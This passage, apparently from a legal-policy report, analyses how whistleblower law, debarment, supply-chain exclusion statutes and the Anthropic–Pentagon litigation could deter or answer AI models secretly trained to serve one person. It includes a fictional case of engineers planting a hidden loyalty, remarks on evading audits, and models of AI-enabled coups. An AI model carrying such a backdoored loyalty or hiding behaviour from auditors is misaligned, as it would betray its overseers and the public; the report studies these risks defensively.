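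An agency could reduce these problems by making the signer personally responsible for the inquiry and not for the model. The vendor would have to give the signer enough staff, access to every log, and the right to refuse to sign without losing their job. The vendor could also promise to pay the legal costs of anyone who signed honestly. Careful people would then be more willing to take the job, and a dishonest signer could still be held liable.

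### Protection for employees who report

The FCA's retaliation provision protects employees, contractors and agents who lawfully try to stop a violation, whether or not they file a qui tam suit. An employee has three years to sue and, if they win, can get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months could recover up to $1.2 million in doubled back pay, although a court could subtract earnings from another job.

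The employee must connect the retaliation to an effort to stop fraud on the government. An engineer who tells a manager that a model "seems dangerous" may have trouble making that connection. It would be safer to write that the model appears to favor one person and that this contradicts what the vendor told the agency.

A separate law protects employees of federal contractors who report a violation of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial danger to public safety. It fits a safety concern better than the FCA does. The employee can report to an inspector general, a member of Congress, the officials who oversee the contract, or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A social media post or a call to a reporter would not qualify.

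Neither law guarantees that an engineer will find work afterward. Appeals courts disagree about whether the FCA protects former employees from retaliation that begins after they leave. The Tenth Circuit ruled in 2018 that it does not, while the Sixth Circuit held in 2021 that a hospital's former employee could sue over alleged blacklisting. Few companies train frontier models, so an engineer with a bad reference from one of them might have few other places to work.

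Employees who gather evidence of a violation also risk liability for how they do it. Federal trade-secret law lets an employee confidentially disclose a trade secret to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This could cover disclosing a sample of the "tone improvements" dataset, but it would not excuse breaking into a restricted system to get it. Copying the whole model onto a home computer would be much harder to justify than preserving a few files and telling investigators where the rest are.

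Employees who work on classified models have less protection against retaliation. The contractor whistleblower law excludes work for intelligence agencies. Other rules forbid retaliation there, but leave enforcement largely to the executive branch. An employee who discovered that a model built for one of those agencies was loyal to a particular person would have to report it through approved channels, and might depend for protection on officials who answer to that person.

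## When can the government exclude a supplier it does not trust?

The government has two main ways to exclude a supplier it distrusts, and neither requires it to win a lawsuit first. It can suspend or debar a company whose conduct shows it is not responsible enough to hold a contract. It can also exclude a supplier or product as a national-security risk, without finding that anyone committed fraud. The Defense Department used this second power against the AI company Anthropic in March 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September. The court's reading of the law would easily cover a suspected secret loyalty, as well as a great deal of ordinary business conduct.

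### Suspension and debarment

Under part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may award contracts only to responsible companies. Officials can bar a company or person they cannot currently trust, but only to protect the government, not to punish. They must therefore judge whether the contractor is responsible now, and a company that has fired the wrongdoers and repaired its controls can argue that it is.

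An official can debar a contractor after a conviction or civil judgment for offenses such as fraud, bribery or falsifying records. Without a conviction or judgment, the official needs a preponderance of the evidence that the contractor seriously violated a contract, that a senior manager knowingly failed to disclose credible evidence of an FCA violation, or that there is another equally serious cause. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years.

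Suspension is faster than debarment and requires less proof. The official must have "adequate evidence" of misconduct and find that the government needs immediate protection. Evidence is adequate if it supports a reasonable belief that the misconduct happened, and an indictment for fraud is enough by itself. The suspension ends if no legal proceedings begin within 12 months, although the Justice Department can ask for six more months.

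The contractor has 30 days to respond to a suspension or proposed debarment, and may get a hearing if important facts are in dispute. In the meantime, it can't win new contracts anywhere in the executive branch. It can later challenge the decision in federal district court.

The rules also let an agency attribute an employee's fraud to the company if it occurred "in connection with" the employee's work for the company, or if the company knew of it or acquiesced. The three engineers in the fictional case planted the loyalty while doing their jobs, so an agency could probably attribute their conduct to the vendor even where a court would not do so under the FCA. The agency could debar the engineers too, but that might not stop another contractor from hiring them for jobs without management duties.

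Many cases end in an administrative agreement, in which the company accepts conditions, often for about three years, to avoid being barred. The fictional vendor might agree to retrain the model from a clean checkpoint, keep logs its engineers can't edit, and pay for a monitor who reports to the agency. It could also offer the kind of signed statements about hidden objectives that GSA can't require in its standard clause.

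### Large contractors and the threat of a bar

Agencies debar many contractors, but rarely the biggest ones. The committee that coordinates these cases across the government counted about 480 suspensions and 1,330 debarments in fiscal 2018, but did not show how many involved large companies. In 2002, the Project On Government Oversight looked at 43 of the largest contractors and found that agencies had suspended or debarred only one of them since 1990, General Electric, which was suspended for five days.

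Later suspensions of large companies varied in length and strictness. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units because Boeing had obtained documents belonging to its rival Lockheed Martin during a competition for rocket launches. The suspension lasted 20 months, but the Air Force made exceptions for some launches. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM and lifted the suspension after about a week. It suspended BP in November 2012 over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and ended that suspension in March 2014 through a five-year agreement.

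Critics say that some contractors are "too big to debar". If an agency depends on one company for rockets or software, barring that company would also hurt the agency, and the company knows it. A small firm has no such protection and may not be able to afford the lawyers and monitors that an administrative agreement requires. Defenders of the system answer that debarment is supposed to protect the government, so it makes little sense to bar a large company that has reformed. They add that an agreement can change how a company works, while a bar only excludes it for three years. Both points are sound, but the defense is weaker when nobody can verify the reform. It is easier for a monitor to check that Boeing no longer has Lockheed's documents than to check that a model no longer has a loyalty.

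AI makes the dependence worse in one respect, because few companies sell frontier models and an agency may have approved only one for its classified network. But a model may be easier to replace than a rocket if the agency has built its systems to accept models from several vendors. Under the rules, an official can limit a debarment to one division or type of product, so an agency could bar a suspect family of models and keep buying the company's other software.

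Debarment also does little about a model the agency already uses, because existing contracts can continue unless the agency ends them. If an official debarred the fictional vendor just after the tenth invoice, the agency could keep using the disloyal model and pay the remaining 14 invoices.

### The two supply-chain statutes

Supply-chain exclusion is based on the danger a product poses. Congress passed laws that banned Kaspersky and Huawei by name, but two other statutes let officials choose which suppliers to exclude.

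The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives the government two ways to exclude a supplier. Under the first, a council of agencies recommends an exclusion, and the secretary of defense, the secretary of homeland security or the director of national intelligence can then issue an order covering the systems that official oversees. Under the second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, an agency head can exclude a supplier for that agency alone. An older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to the Defense Department's national security systems.

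| Power | Who decides | What the decision requires | Supplier's chance to respond | Where a supplier can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Agency official | Adequate evidence and an immediate need | 30 days, after the suspension starts | District court |
| Debarment | Agency official | A conviction, a judgment or a preponderance of the evidence | 30 days, before the final decision | District court |
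| FASCSA order | Two secretaries or the intelligence director, each for their own systems | A supply-chain risk | 30 days, after notice of the council's recommendation | D.C. Circuit |
| Section 4713 | Head of an agency | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | 30 days, which the agency can delay if the need is urgent | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
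| Section 3252 | Secretary of defense or of a military service | The same written finding | None guaranteed | District court, though the department can block some bid protests |

The statutes define the risk differently, and those differences later decided much of Anthropic's case. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system to spy on it, disrupt it or "otherwise degrade its function, use, or operation" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). It also requires the department to give Congress a summary of the risk. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", and covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use.

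The government had not yet issued a FASCSA order when the law firm McCarter & English (2024) published its guide to the system. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes the first one, which bars Acronis AG, a Swiss company known for backup software, from intelligence agencies' contracts and from systems that hold a sensitive class of intelligence. The order has no end date. It took effect in July 2025, but the government did not publish it until September. The National Law Review noted that the government gave no reason for the exclusion.

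Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. A contractor could therefore keep using a disloyal model for weeks before seeing an order against it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for national-security customers prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a similar term, and Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

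Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) recounts that the government had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which might have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. On February 27 President Trump and Hegseth instead announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under sections 4713 and 3252. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

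The department explained its reasons mainly in a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic had refused to allow all lawful uses and could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. The episode made the department doubt that the software would keep working. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

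The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might impose new restrictions later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the department in that court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

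Anthropic argued that Congress wrote these laws to stop hostile states and other bad actors, and that the department was punishing the company for its views on AI safety. It estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company also pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The department could answer that removing software from military systems takes time. But an agency that took six months to remove a secretly disloyal model would remain exposed for that long after deciding the model was dangerous.

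### Two courts reach different results

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because each statute had its own path through the courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26, and the government appealed, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the other case. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on every claim except one about the president's own authority. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation resting on an "empty invocation of national security", a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

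Section 4713 cases go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to pause the exclusion during an active military conflict, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the department.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied heavily on the fact, which Anthropic did not dispute, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Together with the dispute over the overseas operation, this left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

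The majority gave the key verbs in section 4713 their broad dictionary meanings. To "manipulate" a product is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function is to decline to allow it. The court accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so on this reading a vendor can be a risk without a bad motive.

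The department did not have to show that Anthropic had secretly tampered with a model or planned to. The lack of a kill switch did not help Anthropic much either, because the department would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape each one through training. The majority also let Hegseth make "a clean break" without first examining every possible use of Claude for a less intrusive solution.

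The court also ruled for the department on procedure and free speech. Anthropic received a notice on March 4 but didn't get the supporting materials until March 19. It then responded, and in June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The court held that any error in skipping advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case without changing the decision. On free speech, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic favors more AI regulation.

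The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that statute defines the risk more narrowly. But Lin found retaliation in the same events that the D.C. Circuit saw as a contract dispute.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

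CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, likewise objects that the ruling treats open license terms as hostile acts. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) that the record of Congress's deliberations shows it had different threats in mind.

The text supports the majority's reading in one important respect, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier law. But that change mainly widens who can pose a risk. It is weaker evidence about whether the person must do something underhanded, and Henderson's argument is stronger on that question.

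On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

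### Acting on a suspicion

Exclusion has a big advantage over the FCA for an agency that suspects a secret loyalty, because it doesn't require proof of what happened. Suppose the agency's testers report after the fifth invoice that the fictional model seems to favor one person, and estimate a 30% chance that the loyalty is deliberate. An FCA plaintiff with only that evidence would lose, because the claim has to be more likely true than not. But section 4713 covers the risk that someone "may" corrupt a product, and a 30% chance of disloyalty is a serious risk in a model that writes intelligence briefings. If the agency excluded the model and ended the contract, it would avoid the remaining 19 payments, worth $47.5 million, and any further harm from the model.

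The agency also wouldn't have to decide whose knowledge counts as the vendor's, because "any person" includes three engineers acting against their employer. Section 3252 would be a less certain basis, because a court might not consider an American engineer who wants to help a politician "an adversary".

A planted loyalty should qualify under Henderson's reading of section 4713 too, since it is an unwanted function that someone added by deception. Henderson's reading and the majority's differ when the agency can see the behavior but not the intent behind it. When Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had meant it to. The majority's approach would let an agency exclude such a model anyway, while Henderson's would require some evidence of deception, although the agency might not need much because the statute focuses on risk.

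The vendor could argue that the agency had a less intrusive option, such as its right under the GSA clause to suspend use of the model while auditors examine the weights. Agencies should often try that first, and an honest vendor would have good reason to cooperate. But after the D.C. Circuit's decision, an agency probably doesn't have to do so before excluding the vendor.

Because agencies can act quickly and on little proof, they will also sometimes exclude an innocent vendor. Auditing tools wrongly flag some clean models, and the Acronis order shows that the government might not publish its reasons. A company can't explain its model's answers if it doesn't know which ones looked suspicious. But if the agency told the whole company, any guilty engineers would learn which tests to evade. The agency could instead give the evidence to a few managers and an outside auditor who had no part in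 training the model.

An exclusion may also fail to cover some dangerous uses of a supplier's product. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Judge Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system. If a coding model were disloyal, this would be one of its most dangerous uses. An order meant to guard against disloyal models would need to cover the tools contractors use as well as the products they deliver.

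### Using the same power for other reasons

A low standard of evidence for excluding disloyal models also makes it easy to exclude loyal ones. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which counts as "manipulating" the product under the majority's definition. Anthropic's disagreement with the department set it apart from other developers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will become more careful about airing such disputes in public.

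The ruling may also reward concealment. Anthropic published its restrictions and argued about them openly, which gave the department most of its evidence. A vendor whose engineers had planted a loyalty in its model could sign the "any lawful use" term without complaint and look like the safer supplier. The department reasonably worried about hidden behavior. In California, it argued that undisclosed guardrails in Claude might endanger troops and civilians, Lawfare reported. But neither a contract term about permitted uses nor a switch to another opaque model reveals what a model has learned.

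The department could have ended its own contracts through ordinary procurement channels, as the Yale Journal on Regulation noted. That would have dealt with an unacceptable contract term with much less harm to Anthropic. But it would not have stopped other contractors from building Claude into military systems, which is the best argument for using exclusion even when the dispute is about openly stated limits. Congress could address both concerns by reserving section 4713 for concealed behavior and letting agencies use ordinary contract terms to tell their contractors which openly restricted models they may not use.

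Officials who benefit from a model's hidden loyalty would have no reason to exclude that model, and they could use the same statute to exclude a competitor whose model would not serve them. An employee who finds a hidden loyalty can file a qui tam suit without an official's permission, though the government may later seek to dismiss it, but can't file anything that forces an agency to exclude the supplier. Congress could require agencies to send it every credible report of a hidden loyalty, and a written explanation whenever they decide to keep using the model.

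## Does liability after the fact deter insiders who seek power?

Liability is unlikely to deter insiders who think they have a good chance of taking power, because success could put them in charge of the people who enforce the law. But it can still make a plot harder to hide, and so less likely to succeed, if it gives honest managers, signers and colleagues something to lose by staying quiet or something to gain by speaking up.

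### The economics of deterrence

The standard economic model of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker 1974), which assumes that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. In a simple version of the model, the threat of punishment deters an offense if the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the gain.

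Suppose a contractor could pad its invoices by $1 million. If there is a 40% chance that it will have to pay triple damages, the expected cost is $1.2 million, which is more than it would gain. At 30%, the expected cost is $900,000, which is less than it would gain. If we ignore the penalty for each claim, triple damages deter this contractor only when the chance of paying them is above one in three. If it expects to settle for double damages, the chance has to be above one in two.

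In this simple model of deterrence, a government could halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment, and deter just as many people for less money. Becker showed that this trade-off fails if offenders like risk, because they respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the severity of punishment. He cited research on seven felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. People who would gamble their careers on seizing power may well like risk, so raising FCA damages from triple to sixfold might deter them less than doubling the chance of catching them.

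### Damages that nobody can pay

A fine larger than a person's wealth deters no better than a fine equal to it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. That person will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

If an engineer in the fictional case owed the full $180 million but had only $2 million, the other $178 million would not deter them any further. The threat of prison doesn't depend on wealth, which is one reason criminal penalties matter more to an engineer than triple damages do.

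Companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for. Shavell imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, a corrupted coding model goes undetected for nine months, and governments and companies then have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Few AI developers could pay for that work, even if a court allowed the government to recover the cost.

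FCA damages also fall mainly on the company, because it has most of the money. If a $180 million judgment reduced the value of the fictional vendor's shares by the same amount, an executive who owned 1% of the company would lose $1.8 million. An engineer without shares would lose nothing unless the government sued them. The other shareholders, who had no part in the plot, would bear most of the loss.

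### When success removes the punishment

Unlike a contractor that defrauds the government of $1 million, a group that takes control of the government may no longer be subject to the same laws and courts. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI systems that do their work might comply.

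The report describes three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that openly serve them instead of the institution they lead. Insiders could build secret loyalties into systems that many organizations use. And a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves, giving them an advantage in weapons, hacking or strategy that nobody could match.

The deterrence model needs a small change to cover such a group. Let *s* be the chance that the plot succeeds, *V* the value of success to the plotters, *p* the chance of punishment if the plot fails, and *F* the size of the punishment. If a successful group escapes punishment, the threat deters the plotters only when

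(1 − *s*)*pF* > *sV*.

Suppose the plot has a 20% chance of success, and a failed plot leads to punishment half the time. If the punishment is 10 and success is worth 100, the expected punishment is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, while the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The punishment would have to exceed 50 to deter the plotters. Even if every failed plot led to a punishment of 10, that wouldn't be enough, because the expected punishment would rise only to 8.

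If the chance of success falls to 3%, the expected punishment rises to 0.97 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.85 and the expected gain falls to 3, so the same penalty now deters the plotters. The break-even chance of success is *pF* / (*V* + *pF*), or about 4.8% with these values.

Cutting the chance of success, *s*, both shrinks the expected gain and makes punishment more likely. When *s* is 20%, cutting it by one percentage point makes the plot worse for the plotters by 1.05 units, compared with only 0.08 for adding one percentage point to *p*, so cutting *s* is about 13 times as effective per point.

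These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves a lot out. It treats the plotters as one person who has no scruples and neither likes nor fears risk. It assumes that a failed plot does them no harm unless someone punishes them. It also measures the value of power and the harm of prison in the same units, which few people could do even for themselves.

Deterrence depends on the plotters' own estimates of *s* and *p*. If the true chance of success is 3% but overconfident plotters believe it is 20%, the threat of liability won't stop them from trying. An agency should therefore tell a vendor's staff that audits will happen, even if it keeps the tests secret.

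A group that succeeds may not be completely safe either. Let *q* be the chance that courts or a later government remove and punish it. The expected gain then becomes *s*[(1 − *q*)*V* − *qF*]. In the 20% example, the threat would deter the plotters only if *q* exceeded about 73%. Independent courts help, but only if plotters believe those courts would probably survive the takeover.

### How liability could make a plot fail

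Most people at an AI company aren't part of any plot, and Becker's original model fits them much better. An honest board wants to keep its federal contracts and avoid a $180 million judgment. If fear of FCA liability leads the board to log every change to the training data, the three engineers are more likely to be caught, even if they never think about the FCA.

The choice of liability rule affects how well liability deters. Shavell compared strict liability, where a party pays for any harm it causes, with a negligence rule, where it pays only if it was careless. Suppose a small AI company has $11 million in assets, and spending $1 million on logs and reviews would cut the chance of a $100 million loss from 10% to 2%. The spending is well worth it for society because it reduces the expected loss by $8 million.

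Under strict liability, the company would not keep the logs. It expects to pay $1.1 million without them (10% of $11 million), but keeping them would bring its total expected cost to $1.22 million, made up of $1 million for the logs and $220,000 in expected liability. Under a negligence rule, the company would keep the logs, because careful companies owe nothing and the logs cost less than the $1.1 million it would otherwise expect to pay.

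The FCA is closer to a negligence rule, but it requires less of companies, because carelessness alone doesn't make them liable. If a court treats the engineers' knowledge as the company's, a company could be liable even with good logs, so one with few assets would have less reason to pay for them.

Liability can also make accomplices harder to recruit. Suppose the plot has a 20% chance of success if everyone keeps the secret and fails if anyone reports it. If each participant independently has a 10% chance of reporting, three engineers keep the secret 73% of the time, and the plot has a 14.6% chance of success overall. A plot that needed 20 people would stay secret only 12% of the time and have a 2.4% chance of success, low enough for the original penalty to deter it. If AI lets plotters manage with fewer people, the penalty is therefore less likely to deter them.

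Each engineer would need about a 38% chance of reporting to bring the three-person plot below the break-even point of 4.8%. Signed statements might help, since an engineer who has to lie in writing may reconsider. The reward for whistleblowers might also help, but its size depends on the government's financial loss. Suppose an engineer has a 30% chance of winning a suit and would receive 20% of the recovery. If the court found the model worthless and the vendor could pay $180 million, the expected reward would be $10.8 million. If the court found no loss, the expected reward would be at most about $41,000, even if the model had threatened an election.

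### What studies of the False Claims Act found

The best evidence that the FCA deters fraud comes from health care. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis 2023) examines four groups of successful whistleblower cases about Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people. The cases involved hundreds of defendants and $1.9 billion in settlements.

Leder-Luis compared spending on the kinds of care the whistleblowers had identified as fraudulent with spending on similar care that the suits did not affect. He estimated that the suits saved Medicare $18.9 billion in the five years after filing, net of extra spending on substitute treatments. The federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all whistleblower cases in 2018.

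Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) questioned the method for allowing comparison spending to come from different years, which gives the researcher an extra choice when fitting the data. The post still accepted the conclusion because the gains were so large compared with the costs. The estimate omits any effect on types of fraud the whistleblowers didn't identify, so the full benefit may be greater. But the cases were among the largest successful ones, and a typical suit probably saves much less.

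These results apply more to the vendor than to the engineers. Hospitals and doctors wanted to keep billing Medicare, so they had a reason to change after a suit. An AI company that wants more federal contracts might likewise improve its controls after watching a competitor pay $50 million. But people who need a model to act once, during a disputed election, have no later sales to protect. The savings also came only after whistleblowers had exposed a practice, which may be too late for a plot that succeeds the first time.

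The evidence is better on whether larger rewards bring out more whistleblowers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals-court decisions raised the rewards whistleblowers could expect in only some parts of the country. In the affected courts, the number of suits rose by 6.9%. The Justice Department also investigated the average allegation there for 36.5% longer, and a larger share of cases settled, which suggests that the extra suits weren't mostly frivolous.

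A similar increase would do little to stop the three engineers. If it raised each one's chance of reporting from 10% to 10.7%, the plot's chance of success would fall only from 14.6% to about 14.2%. The comparison is crude because a count of suits doesn't measure how likely one conspirator is to confess. The study also measured an increase in existing rewards, and the difference between having rewards and having none might be much larger.

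The money a whistleblower can expect may matter less to AI engineers than to other employees. Dey and colleagues estimated it at about $140,000, roughly three years' pay for a typical rank-and-file worker. For an engineer who earns $400,000, that is about four months' pay. More than a third of the employees in the study reported being fired, and only about a fifth avoided retaliation. On average, whistleblowers' long-term income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues.

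### What coups show about success and punishment

Coups are a closer comparison because coup plotters also want power and may control the courts if they win. In *Seizing Power*, Singh collected 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and found that about half failed. If a plot had a 50% chance of success, the punishment in the earlier example would have to exceed 200 to deter it.

That success rate probably overstates the chances of a typical conspiracy. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled another list of coups, included only open attempts by people within the state to remove a government. Such data leave out plots that collapsed in private or that fear of punishment prevented. The three engineers would spend most of their plot in secret, before any open attempt.

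*Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that the expected chance of success significantly affected whether people attempted a coup. Its statistical model accounts for the fact that researchers observe success or failure only when someone makes an attempt. The finding supports the emphasis on *s* in the deterrence model, although a secret plot inside an AI company could differ from a military coup in many ways.

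Punishment for a failed coup is not always certain or severe. An article on Portside cites an estimate that 40% of coup conspirators receive relatively light punishment. Governments often demote, dismiss or exile them, partly to avoid provoking their supporters. A government that depended on a vendor's models might have similar reasons to punish the vendor's chief executive lightly.

Researchers disagree about why some coups succeed. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh thinks the outcome depends mainly on what officers expect other officers to do. Few want to be on the losing side, so coup leaders try to appear to have already won. They may bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them, according to a review in Australian Outlook. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions Singh's explanation, arguing that soldiers' loyalty mattered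 more than coordination or messages in one of his own examples.

Liability could help under either explanation. Loyal officials already have a reason to refuse, and a law that clearly forbids the plot would support their refusal. Officials who only want to be on the winning side would weigh the threat of punishment against the plot's chance of success. Suppose one of them would gain 10 if the plot succeeded and would have a 50% chance of receiving a punishment of 10 if it failed. This official would join only if the plot seemed to have at least a 33% chance of success. Raising the chance of punishment to 90% would raise that threshold to 47%.

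For the leader, who would gain 100, the same change would raise the threshold only from 4.8% to 8.3%. The law therefore has more influence over people who would gain little from the plot than over the person it would put in power. But if a bluff convinced the official that the plot was 60% likely to succeed, even the 90% chance of punishment wouldn't be enough to deter them.

### Engineers, chief executives and heads of government

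The same law can be a serious threat to a junior engineer but only a minor one to the person the model serves. The table gives invented values for three people who might join or lead a plot. The last column shows the highest chance of the plot succeeding at which the threat would still deter each person.

| Person | Value of success | Chance of punishment after failure | Size of punishment | Highest chance of success that the threat can deter |
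|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer helping someone else | 10 | 50% | 10 | 33% |
| Chief executive seeking power | 100 | 30% | 10 | 2.9% |
| Head of government seeking to keep power | 100 | 5% | 10 | 0.5% |

A junior engineer would usually receive only a small share of the power, so the threat of prison may outweigh the reward. If the plot had a 20% chance of success, the chief executive would have to offer the engineer something worth more than 20, such as money or a senior position, to make joining worthwhile. An engineer who strongly believed in the cause might not need an offer.

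The chief executive gains more from success and is harder to catch. They may be able to override access controls, choose who signs the attestations and decide which records the company keeps. A rich chief executive also has more to lose, but doubling the punishment to 20 would raise the figure in the table only from 2.9% to 5.7%. The best hope is that someone the chief executive doesn't control, such as an outside auditor, will make the plot fail.

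In an autocoup, leaders who already hold office use illegal means to extend their power. A head of government who attempted one might keep control of prosecutors even if it failed. A US president can also pardon accomplices for federal crimes. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A secret deal with an AI company might not be an official act, but prosecutors would first have to persuade a court of that.

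### When the beneficiary controls enforcement

Congress expanded private FCA suits in 1986 partly because it didn't trust the government to police itself. Auditors had found the Defense Department paying $400 for hammers and $600 for toilet seats. Senator Chuck Grassley, who sponsored the change, described it in PBS's *Whistleblowers win with False Claims Act, but does it actually deter fraud?* as "empowering people when government is not doing its job". A relator who discovered that a model served the president would need the same power.

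The Justice Department can remove much of the deterrent by asking a court to dismiss a whistleblower's suit. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a doctor accused a company of helping hospitals overbill Medicare. The department declined to join the suit, and the doctor pursued it for years. The department then asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the burden of litigating it outweighed its likely value.

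The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the department. It held that the government can join a suit late and then seek to dismiss it, and that judges should grant such requests in nearly all cases. A judge should usually accept a reasonable argument from the government that the suit's burdens outweigh its benefits, even if the relator makes a credible case for continuing. In a suit about a secret loyalty, the department could cite the burden of reviewing classified records or the danger of revealing how a military model works. Both concerns could be genuine, so a judge would find it hard to tell when the department was using them as an excuse.

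A relator could still argue that the department was dismissing the suit to protect the president, and might persuade a judge that this was one of the rare exceptions. But the best evidence would probably be in the department's own files.

Administrations also choose which kinds of fraud to pursue. Gibson Dunn describes how the current administration has used the FCA to advance its policies on corporate diversity programs, import duties and gender-related care. Setting such priorities is normal, but the same freedom would let a president's appointees give low priority to a case about a disloyal model.

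An agency run by the president's allies could weaken a case before anyone filed it. It could waive the attestation, so the vendor would never sign a false statement. It could also confirm that the model was loyal to the president and keep paying for it, which under *Escobar* would be very strong evidence that the loyalty was immaterial. Or it could order a model that openly favored the president. The vendor then wouldn't have deceived anyone, and the FCA wouldn't apply, although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider openly loyal AI systems a danger too.

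Some enforcement would remain outside the president's control. Many states have their own false claims laws, and 15 of them shared in the Cisco settlement. A state that bought the disloyal model could sue over its own payments, and state prosecutors could bring charges that a president can't pardon. If the group later lost power, a new administration might also have time to sue, since the FCA deadline can extend to ten years. In the deterrence model, these possibilities raise *q*, the chance that plotters are punished even if they succeed. But *q* might still be very low for plotters who expected to stay in power for decades.

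### Checks before deployment

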